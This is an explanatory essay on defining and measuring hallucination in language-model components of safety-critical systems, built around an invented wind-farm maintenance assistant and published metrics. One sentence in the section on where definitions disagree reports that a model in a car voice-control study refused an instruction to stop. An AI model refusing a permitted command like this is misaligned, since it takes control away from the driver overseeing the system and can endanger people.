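# Measuring hallucination in language-model components of safety-critical systems

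## Language-model components and the vocabulary of safety engineering

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Engineers now build such models into vehicles, clinical software, maintenance tools and military analysis, usually as one part among many. A part whose output comes from the model is a language-model component. The best-known defect of these components is hallucination, a plausible output that conflicts with the facts, the supplied source or the constraints of the task. Definitions vary, and the choice among them changes the count. A hallucination in a chat window mostly wastes time, but one in a vehicle or a hospital can injure people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucination an open challenge for safety-critical use. Most methods for counting hallucinations come from machine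 learning, while the terms for deciding whether the count is tolerable come from safety engineering, the discipline behind railway signals and emergency shut-down valves.

### How a language model produces text

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and its output is a probability distribution over the next token. The function does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot. Confusingly, people also call the larger system a "language model".

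*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), an essay on mathematics and AI, describes how the larger system uses the model to generate text. Software picks one token from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the whole sequence back through the model, repeating these steps until it picks a special token that means "stop". A setting called the temperature controls whether the software always takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

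Suppose a technician asks how tightly to turn a bolt, and the model has so far written "Tighten to". It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct figure, 450 newton-metres, and 0.1 to 540, which belongs to a similar bolt. (The numbers are made up, and each figure counts as one token for simplicity.) Software that always picks the most likely token prints 450, while software that samples from these probabilities prints 540 about one time in ten, in an equally confident sentence. Neither method checks the figure against the manual.

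Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same point using the question of who first walked on the Moon. A user who asks this is really asking which words are likely to follow "The first person to walk on the Moon was", given the statistics of public text. The model answers correctly because most of that text is correct. It uses the same procedure to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and the procedure does not distinguish history from fiction.

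A model may still contain information about truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that a model's internal activations partly predict whether its answers are accurate, but the basic loop makes no separate use of that information.

Training does not supply the missing check either. During pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text does not label statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even error-free training text can push a model into error.

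Their proof turns the model into a sorter. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement when the probability it assigns to that statement exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for any model,

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

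Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted statements departs from their true total. The corrections |V|/|E| and δ are often small. For a person's birthday, |V|/|E| is low because one date is right and 364 are wrong, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. When both are small, a model that is bad at distinguishing valid statements from errors must also generate errors often.

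Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and hopeless when there is none, as with a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, the proof shows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals cause few errors because they appear so often in the text. The torque for a particular bolt in one revision of a manual seems much more like a birthday than a capital.

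The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training lowers the error rate, as does giving the model the relevant page of the manual. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. But someone has to add and test these remedies.

### Where the component sits

How much a false sentence matters depends on who or what acts on it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of language models in cars into four roles, which also apply to other industries with little adjustment.

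| Role | What the component does | Example from cars |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does work that is not safety-critical, inside a field that is | Recognises speech for the infotainment system |
| Risk assessment | Helps analysts look for hazards | Lists possible hazards across driving conditions before deployment |
| Real-time decision assistance | Monitors or explains decisions as they happen | Explains why the driving system is turning, as in Wayve's LINGO-2 |
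| Real-time control or planning | Turns an instruction into action | Converts a spoken command into driving instructions, as in Talk2Drive |

The rows are not fully separate, because a component's role depends on its place in the system and can't be determined from the model alone. In Talk2Drive, an open-source system that Feakins and colleagues later tested, one model transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets the transcript, and software turns the result into a command that moves the vehicle. Speech recognition is harmless support when it is used to pick a song, but in Talk2Drive it is the first stage of vehicle control. The role of risk assessment is also easy to misjudge, because the component may be switched off long before the car reaches the road, yet every car built on the analysis inherits any hazard it missed.

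Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, make a coarser distinction between virtual agency (producing text or images) and physical agency (moving a robot arm or a car). They hold that false information in virtual settings generally poses no physical risk. That seems right for image generators but too optimistic for systems that give advice, because a person who follows false repair instructions can cause physical harm about as easily as a machine can.

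In all four roles, the company that installs the component has usually bought the model from someone else. Feakins and colleagues stress that such a company has little control over the training data and can see little of the model's workings. The company can still observe what the component does in its own system, which is why measurement matters so much.

### The safety engineer's terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains it in a short guide, IEC (2004), using the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When workers lift the cover to clean the blade, a switch on the cover cuts the motor and applies a brake.

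Electropedia, the commission's online dictionary, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm (*hazard*, 2013). The spinning blade is a hazard even if it never cuts anyone. A *safety function* is what a system must do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. In the guide's safety function for the blade, when the cover rises 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second. A later slide deck, IEC (2022), gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve must open in two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

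A *demand* is an occasion when the function has to work. Each lift of the cover is a demand, and there may be many a day or fewer than one a month.

A *failure mode* is a way a part can fail. The switch on the cover might stick in the "closed" position, or it might report that a shut cover is open. Whether either failure matters depends on the rest of the machine. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* page, which reproduces definitions from an ISO technical report on safety systems, gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous only if a safety system relies on closing it.

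In the same definitions, a *dangerous failure* is one that tends to impede the safety action. The stuck switch is a dangerous failure because it leaves the blade spinning under a raised cover, while the broken switch is not, because it stops the motor unnecessarily but hurts nobody. For components that give advice and perform no safety action, a wider definition is more useful, in which a dangerous failure is any failure that can lead to harm in the system as built and used.

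An *integrity level* specifies how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 defines four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding), each with a numerical target. A risk assessment sets the level based on the severity of the injury and how often people face the hazard. In the guide, the blade's interlock has SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, from switch to brake, so a language model cannot have one by itself.

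An *assurance case* (called a safety case when it covers only safety) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the blade, it might combine the wiring diagram, timed brake tests and inspection records with the reasons these are enough. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. They also report that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned that safety cases can become mere paperwork.

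### A maintenance assistant at a wind farm

The wind farm in this example and its numbers are invented. Its technicians carry tablets with an assistant that answers questions. When a technician types a question, software fetches passages from the turbine manuals, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The technicians ask 10,000 questions a year, and each question is one demand.

A wrong answer to many of these questions, such as which form to fill in or where to find a diagram, is unlikely to hurt anyone. Other questions are about isolation, the procedure for disconnecting a machine from its energy sources and locking it off before anyone reaches inside. Others are about a bolt's torque or a limit, such as the highest wind speed at which people may work on the turbine. The assistant's dangerous failure is to state a wrong isolation step, torque or limit as fact. If it replies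 that the manuals do not cover the question, that is an abstention, and the technician looks elsewhere.

The turbine has classical safety functions. In a gale it must turn its blades out of the wind before they overspin, an example from the commission's brochure *Functional safety*. Nobody has defined a safety function this clearly for the assistant, which belongs in the decision-assistance row of the table, but the standard can still cover it. The IEC guide lists among its examples "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety", and it counts the critical actions of a human operator as part of the safety system. Whether IEC 61508 formally applies to this tablet would depend on the risk assessment, because the standard does not apply when the required integrity is below SIL 1.

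### Neither wear nor an ordinary bug

Safety engineers classify failures by cause. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure*, an industry glossary entry, defines a random hardware failure as one that happens at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a relay spring snapping from fatigue. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", as Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) quotes IEC 61508, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like will remove it. Software bugs are the standard example.

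According to exida's functional safety white paper *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committees chose to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones. This omission is large, since a British study of 34 control-system incidents, summarised in the IEC slides, found that the primary cause of 44% of the failures was in the specification.

The cause of a failure also determines which remedies work. Ron Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that engineers duplicate parts because two parts that wear out independently seldom fail together, since the probability of both failing is the product of their individual probabilities. Duplication does not protect against a mistake in a program's specification, because both copies fail at the same moment.

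Ordinary hallucination needs no hardware fault, so the assistant can print a wrong torque value when nothing has worn out. But soft errors, which are transient faults such as a flipped bit, can also cause hallucinations. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, injected such errors into running models and classified the resulting hallucinations.

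Hallucination is also a poor match for a bug. Electropedia's 2015 entry for *systematic failure*, from the commission's general vocabulary, describes a failure that occurs consistently under particular conditions, so that an engineer can reproduce it by restoring those conditions. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one man's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. In ten trials, it gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 (there is one). The model failed each time, but the wrong answer varied. A technician who asks for a torque value might likewise get one that is too low one day and too high the next.

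Models also answer some questions wrongly on one run and correctly on the next. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. This reduced the number of both errors and correct answers. The check must therefore have discarded some correct first answers, most likely because the second answer was different, though a model may also have misjudged whether its answers agreed.

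*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classifies software failures as systematic and concludes that reliability techniques from hardware do not apply to machine-learning models. This is persuasive about causes. A wrong torque value in a model's answer comes from the training text, the instructions or the retrieved passages, and it will recur until someone changes one of them. But such a failure can still have a probability. The ISO definitions in the IADC Lexicon include a "failure due to demand", illustrated by the throw of a die, where the chance of a two depends on the throw and not on elapsed time. Similarly, each time a model samples an answer to the same question, there is some chance that the answer will be wrong, and which question comes next is also partly random.

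*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) compares a language-model service to a coin toss, and the comparison suggests two reasons why the probability of hallucination is harder to measure than the odds of a die. Anyone can see how a coin has landed, but a hallucination has to be recognised by rules, people or another model, and these can disagree or share a bias. The coin also stays the same between tosses, whereas a service's model, prompt, retrieval and filters can all change, so any probability holds only for a stated version and a stated mix of questions.

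A test that asks each question once would give the same score to two versions of the wind farm whose errors follow different patterns. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong in both, or 100 a year. At the first farm, every question has an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer on each run. At the second, 1% of questions get the same wrong answer every time. If the software asks every question twice and withholds any answer on which the runs differ, about one wrong answer a year, at most, remains at the first farm, while all 100 remain at the second.

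## Deciding what counts as a hallucination in a given component

The 1% error rate at both wind farms depends on agreement about which answers are wrong, and people often disagree. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define "AI hallucination" and found that researchers use the term inconsistently. A team counting hallucinations in its own component therefore has to choose or write a definition before it runs any test.

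### True of the world or true to the source

Suppose a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how researchers' definitions of hallucination differ. A researcher who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

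The summary researcher is looking for faithfulness errors, which are outputs that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. The question-answering researcher is looking for factual errors, which are false statements about the world. An output can have one kind of error without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A component that copies a misprinted torque from a manual gives an answer that is faithful but false, which could cause a bolt to shear.

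The faithfulness sense came first. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source text, and then to summarisation, where unsupported text counted even if it was true. As models became more capable, researchers extended the word to cover any fluent falsehood, whether or not there was a source text.

Liu and colleagues try to reunite these senses by making the standard of comparison part of the definition. An evaluator has to specify three things: a reference world W, which fixes what is true; a view function V, which selects the part of that world relevant to the input x; and a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when two disagree. A truth function T then labels every claim c in the output as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

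T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in the output.

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the policy ranks the passage above general knowledge, but not if the ranking is reversed. For the wind farm's assistant, the reference world could be the turbine manuals, the view could be the relevant pages, and the policy could be that the newest revision overrides older ones and anything the model learned in training.

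The "unknown" label matters for safety because Liu and colleagues do not count claims labelled unknown as hallucinations. In another of their examples, they give this label to a model's claim that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) has a stricter rule, under which a hallucination is any statement made without qualifying language that is incoherent, factually incorrect or, in the judgement of a competent human expert, unverified. The stricter rule seems better for a torque that nobody can trace, since a technician should not act on a figure merely because nobody has shown it to be false.

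### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers sort hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Usually, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses these definitions. *The Map of Misbelief* also uses "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input, but it defines an extrinsic hallucination as generated information that the model's training data does not support.

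*LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, an article from the German safety-engineering research institute Fraunhofer IKS, nearly reverses the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In the article, a hallucination is extrinsic if the model fabricates or misreports information when working from material supplied from outside, and intrinsic if it arises from the model's own false representations or faulty reasoning.

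| Source of the definition | The passage gives 450 newton-metres and the answer gives 540 | The passage gives no torque and the model supplies a wrong one from memory |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Hallucination* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *The Map of Misbelief* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Fraunhofer IKS | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

The first two rows agree here, but they differ when the model recalls a correct torque value from training that isn't in the passage. The survey's definition makes that value extrinsic, but it seems to fit neither category in *The Map of Misbelief*. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) complicates the distinction further by also counting cases where a model leaves out crucial details of a document as "intrinsic".

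This confusion could lead an engineer to make the wrong repair. Fraunhofer IKS recommends better grounding data or retrieval for extrinsic hallucinations, and better reasoning, calibration and interpretability checks for intrinsic ones. If a supplier reports "mostly intrinsic" errors in the usual sense, a reader of the Fraunhofer article would start work on the model's reasoning, even though the article recommends better grounding for answers that misreport a passage. Replacing the two terms with "contradicts the passage" and "is not in the passage" is safer.

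### What the standards bodies offer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". A footnote in its profile for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. ("Confabulation" is hardly free of them, since neurologists use it for the false memories that some patients sincerely report.)

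The NIST profile defines confabulation in two ways. Its list of risks describes it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead or deceive users. A later section broadens this to include faithfulness errors, where outputs diverge from the prompt or other input, and outputs that contradict earlier statements in the same context. An assessor who cites the profile should therefore specify which definition applies.

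The international standards bodies have offered less guidance so far. In 2025, ISO and the IEC circulated a draft amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, their standard AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft adds entries for "token", "prompt", "large language model" and other terms, but none for hallucination. It mentions hallucination in passing, to note that retrieval helps reduce it. An online shop that sells the draft describes hallucination as content "not directly grounded in source data", but this is the shop's summary, so it would be wrong to quote it as the standard.

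An early outline of ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* lists avoiding hallucinations as an objective but does not define them. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, a specification still in development, may define them, but for now each team has to write its own definition.

### A definition built on constraints

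Most of these definitions assume that an output makes claims. A robot's plan or a steering command is neither true nor false, yet it can still be wrong. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, propose a definition that covers both answers and actions. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks; language models are the best-known kind.)

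On their definition, a hallucination is an output generated by a model that, in actual deployment, conflicts with constraints, deviates from desired behaviour or is completely irrelevant to the task, yet could pass as syntactically plausible in the circumstances. They break this down into four characteristics:

- Compliance: the output meets hard constraints, which nobody may ignore.
- Desirability: the output tries to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function measures.
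- Relevancy: the content stays within a defined set of topics.
- Plausibility: the output resembles normal outputs for the task in its syntax, as measured by a "critic" function.

In logical form, an output is a hallucination when it is

plausible AND (non-compliant OR undesired OR irrelevant).

Chakraborty and colleagues then show in a table how the characteristics apply to different tasks. The rows for question answering, planning and control are the most useful here.

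| Task | Compliance | Desired behaviour | Relevancy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answers match the facts in a database | The tone is informative | Answers do not bring in unrelated topics | The answer is syntactically sound and believable |
| Planning | Each sub-task is feasible | The plan maximises expected return | Extra steps do not lead away from the goal | The plan is reasonable and appears to aim at the goal |
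| Control | Each action is possible | Actions complete the plan efficiently | As for planning | As for planning |

One objection is that this definition covers almost any plausible failure. By the table, a correct answer in a sarcastic tone and a safe but unnecessarily long route are both hallucinations. An assessor can learn very little from a rate that counts these together with false torques. Liu and colleagues want a narrower concept for this reason. They would not call a bad plan a hallucination if the model that made it had an accurate picture of the world.

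Chakraborty and colleagues reply, in effect, that each deployment fixes its own constraints. Developers choose the metrics for each characteristic and may leave some characteristics out, so the wind farm could ignore tone. This answers the objection for a single component if someone writes the constraints down, but it doesn't help anyone compare two components, because a 2% rate against one list of constraints may be better or worse than a 1% rate against another.

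A broad definition of hallucination is still an advantage for safety work, because an engineer needs to record every output that could hurt someone, including a command that no database could show to be false. The team should derive the constraints from the system's hazards and keep hard constraints separate from preferences about style.

### The inevitability theorem

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, strip the problem down to mathematics. In their formal world, a function f assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every possible input s. A language model h is a computable function that always produces some output, and h[i] is the model after training on i correct examples. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i of its training, there is at least one input s for which

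h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

This definition applies to a whole model rather than to individual answers. A single mismatch among infinitely many inputs is enough to meet it, so testers cannot use it to count hallucinations.

The proof relies on diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any set of models that a computer program could list, such as all those whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input length, which includes every current language model. Give each model, at each stage of its training, its own row in a table, and give each possible question a column. Then define the truth so that it disagrees with the table's diagonal. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

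| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1 and model 2 about question 2. The table is infinite, but the same construction works for every row, so every model in the list hallucinates.

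A variation produces more errors. If outputs can be any string, there is always an unused one, so the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of models 0 to n. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question. Applying this to a list of all of one model's training stages gives the main theorem, that for any computable model, there is a computable truth about which it makes infinitely many errors, however long it trains.

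The theorem shows that the model will get some truth wrong, and the proof constructs that truth to contradict the model. It gives no failure rate for a bounded task. If the turbine has 400 bolts, a lookup table can get every torque right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities, and finding a torque in a manual is surely such a problem.

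The argument also applies to any other computable function that always gives an output, including the conventional software in a railway interlocking, and engineers do not reject an interlocking because it fails to compute some unrelated function. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without external aids, such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be sensible advice, but it needs evidence about the errors a model makes on the task in question.

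Xu and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to models that receive information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database. The wind farm's assistant uses retrieval, so the theorem does not apply to it. That does not make the assistant reliable, and Xu and colleagues call the scalability of this approach an open problem.

OpenAI objected that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain from answering. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that occasional refusals are not enough, because once a model answers a question from outside its training data, a mathematician can construct a world in which that answer is wrong.

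Both positions can be right, because the constructed world may differ from the real one. An assistant that answers only from 400 checked torque entries, and declines everything else, makes no false statements about the real turbine. An assistant that also attempts questions outside those entries may hallucinate, and only testing can show how often.

### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a technician asks for a torque value that the retrieved passages do not contain, and the model supplies 450 newton-metres from its training. If the figure is right, the answer contains a faithfulness error but no factual error. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, the claim is true if the reference world includes outside engineering knowledge and unknown if it includes only the passages. A cautious team would record the error, because the technician has no page to check the figure against and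 the next figure the model supplies from its training may be wrong. The team should still record such answers separately from false ones.

Suppose an old revision of the manual gives 420 newton-metres, the revision in force gives 450, and the assistant quotes the old one exactly. The technician then has the wrong torque, even though the language model copied its source correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues count a similar case as a hallucination in their illustration of a driving system, where the model finds a petrol station on the map that has since closed. If the conflict policy puts the current revision first, the quotation is false and counts as a hallucination. The problem has to be fixed in document control or retrieval, so testers should record the cause along with the error.

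Omissions are harder to classify. If an answer gives five of the six steps in an isolation procedure but omits the one that releases pressure from the hydraulic system, every sentence in it may still be true. The definition by Liu and colleagues requires at least one false claim, so it excludes an omission alone. Cossio, as noted, counts omitted crucial details as hallucinations. Chakraborty and colleagues allow either choice, since a team can make "the answer includes every step" a hard constraint.

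Keeping omission as a separate category usually helps, because a test that checks only the sentences in an answer cannot find a missing one. However, if the incomplete answer ends with "the turbine is now isolated", the omission has produced a false claim, which would count as a hallucination under any of the definitions.

Infeasible actions pose a different problem because an instruction such as "pull the red lever" has no truth value. Claim-based definitions can often be applied to what the instruction presupposes, here that a red lever exists, but this is less natural for machine control. Chakraborty and colleagues report that a language model writing robot programs had the robot pick up objects when it was already holding something. Software can directly check whether an action is possible in the current state. This check does not catch actions that are possible but wrong, such as a feasible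 turn into oncoming traffic, so a controller needs further constraints on what the action does.

In Talk2Drive, the voice-control system that Feakins and colleagues tested, the language model works from a transcript of the driver's speech. If a driver asks to turn left but speech recognition transcribes this as "turn right", a language model that orders a right turn has not hallucinated relative to the transcript, but the car still goes the wrong way.

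The right label depends on where the team draws the component's boundary. The mistake is an upstream input error if the component begins at the transcript, but a faithfulness error if it begins at the microphone, because the component has then misreported its source. Feakins and colleagues had people speak their 30 test commands live to stress the whole pathway rather than isolated parts. A test that uses typed commands would miss every error of this kind, so a team that draws the boundary at the transcript needs a separate error count for the complete system.

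Refusals also need their own category. One model in the same study refused when instructed to stop. A refusal contains no false claim and need not be a hallucination, but in a moving car it could be a dangerous failure. On the wind farm, the technician usually just has to consult the manual instead.

The choice of definition can more than double the number of hallucinations counted. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 answers about isolation steps, torques and limits, 60 have some defect. The constraints in the last column are that an answer must not conflict with the manual in force and must include every required warning.

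| Defect (invented numbers) | Answers | Factual error | Faithfulness error | Breaks a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts both the retrieved passage and the manual in force | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True, but missing from the retrieved passages | 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Quotes an outdated manual exactly, and is now wrong | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves out a required warning, but is otherwise right | 12 | No | No | Yes |
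| Total counted | 60 | 18 | 40 | 30 |

The same assistant has a hallucination rate of 1.8%, 4% or 3%.

### A failure specification for the maintenance assistant

The wind farm's engineers can avoid such disputes by writing down their rules before the test. The wind farm and the specification below are both invented.

1. The component runs from the question as the technician typed it to the answer on the tablet. It includes the retrieval software, the prompt and the language model, in the versions under test.
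2. The reference is the manual revision in force for that turbine on the day of the question. It overrides older revisions and anything the model learned in training.
3. A safety claim is a claim about an isolation step, a torque or a limit. An instruction counts as a claim that the technician can and should carry it out.
4. A safety claim is wrong if it contradicts the reference. Where the reference is silent, a responsible engineer decides, and a claim that the engineer cannot confirm counts as wrong.
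5. A safety claim is unsupported if it is right but does not appear in the retrieved passages.
6. Wrong and unsupported safety claims are hallucinations. So are false claims on other subjects, such as which form to fill in.
7. An answer that states at least one wrong safety claim as fact is a dangerous failure. The word "probably" does not excuse a wrong figure unless the answer also tells the technician to check the figure before using it.
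8. An isolation procedure with a missing step is wrong if the answer presents it as complete. Any other missing step or warning is an omission, and testers count it separately until the hazard analysis shows whether it can lead to harm.
9. A reply that the manuals do not cover the question, or that the technician should ask a supervisor, is an abstention. If the manuals do cover the question, testers record the abstention as unnecessary, but not as a hallucination. "No isolation is needed" is a safety claim.
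10. If the technician types the wrong bolt number and the answer is right for that number, testers record an upstream input error. If the question fits two bolts with different torques and the answer silently picks one, it counts as wrong.

Rule 1 makes the retrieval software part of the component, so a supplier cannot excuse an outdated torque value by showing that the model copied it correctly. Rule 7 counts hedged errors as hallucinations, which makes it stricter than several published definitions. NIST describes confabulated content as confidently stated, and *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* exempts statements with qualifying language. Rule 7 includes hedged errors because a technician has to set a torque wrench to a specific number, and could set it to 540 after reading "probably 540".

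Under the specification, 48 of the 1,000 invented answers count as hallucinations, including 18 dangerous failures, and another 12 count as omissions. These counts assume that none of the answers tells the technician to check first. Deleting rule 5 would cut the hallucinations from 48 to 18 without changing any answers, so the engineers should agree on the rules before anyone sees the results.

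## Counting errors against a reference

Now that the rules are written down, the wind farm's engineers can test the assistant. Suppose they draw 200 of the technicians' past questions at random, and the assistant answers all of them (the numbers are again invented). The answers contain 1,000 claims. Checkers compare each claim with the reference and find 30 unsupported ones, spread over 24 answers, four of which are dangerous failures. As in most published metrics, "unsupported" here covers any claim that the reference does not back, whether the claim is false or merely missing from the reference.

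| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims / all claims | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |
| Answers with any hallucination | Answers with at least one unsupported claim / all answers | 24 / 200 = 12% |
| Dangerous answers | Answers that are dangerous failures / all answers | 4 / 200 = 2% |

All three figures are correct, and a supplier could call any of them the assistant's hallucination rate. They all depend on 1,000 decisions about whether a claim agrees with a reference. Most of the research on these metrics is about automating those decisions.

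### Word overlap

The oldest automatic method counts shared words. ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers designed for grading summaries, includes a version called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the output has m and the reference has n, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The reference "Tighten the bolt to 450 newton-metres" has six words. An answer that changes 450 to 540 shares five of them and scores 0.83. The answer "Use 450 Nm" is correct but shares only one word, so it scores 0.22. A common rule treats any answer scoring below 0.3 as hallucinated, so it would fail the correct answer and pass the dangerous one.

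*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and a language-model judge with human judgement. Three people assessed each of 200 answers that a Mistral model had given to questions from Google searches. Both methods found about 96% of the errors that the people identified, but only about 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinated were wrong according to the people, against 74% for the judge. On the study's scale of agreement with humans, ROUGE-L scored 0.142 and the judge 0.723. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, since the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two methods disagreed. They also showed that repetition alone can change a ROUGE score when the facts stay the same.

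Researchers still use word overlap despite years of criticism. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that it correlates poorly with human judgement but remains popular, probably because it needs so little computing power. *Large Language Models Hallucination* also describes such scores as widely adopted.

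BERTScore and similar methods compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves. They can score "Nm" and "newton-metres" as close, but Malin and colleagues warn that they can also score two sentences on the same subject as similar when the sentences state different facts. For example, a sentence that gives the wrong torque for the right bolt could score as close to the correct one.

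Exact match is the crudest method, but it may be the best for a single torque value. It gives full marks to an answer identical to the reference and none to any other. Malin and colleagues consider it useful for short, unambiguous answers. Software could extract the number and unit from the assistant's answer and look them up in a checked table. Exact match doesn't work for an isolation procedure, which a writer can phrase correctly in many ways.

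### Splitting an answer into claims

A longer answer is often partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method therefore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen knowledge source (Wikipedia, for the biographies). For a text y,

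f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but facts that came later in a biography were wrong more often, and that pattern still matters for test design. A test made up of short questions may therefore underestimate the error rate of a component that writes long procedures.

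Min and colleagues state that the score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is not open to reasonable dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for turbine manuals, where an old revision can contradict a new one and a wrong page number matters far less than a wrong torque value.

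The score also does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but does not explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Similarly, an isolation procedure that omits one of its six steps gets a perfect score if the other five are correct. The average also excludes prompts that the model declines, which matters when a component may abstain.

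The reference and the labels can also contain errors. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. In three cases the annotator was wrong, typically because the fact was on another Wikipedia page, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. If the wind farm's 30 unsupported claims contained the same share of mistakes, four of them would have been wrongly counted as errors. The opposite mistake is more worrying for safety, because a false claim marked as supported is missing from the error count. Engineers should therefore re-examine a sample of the supported claims too.

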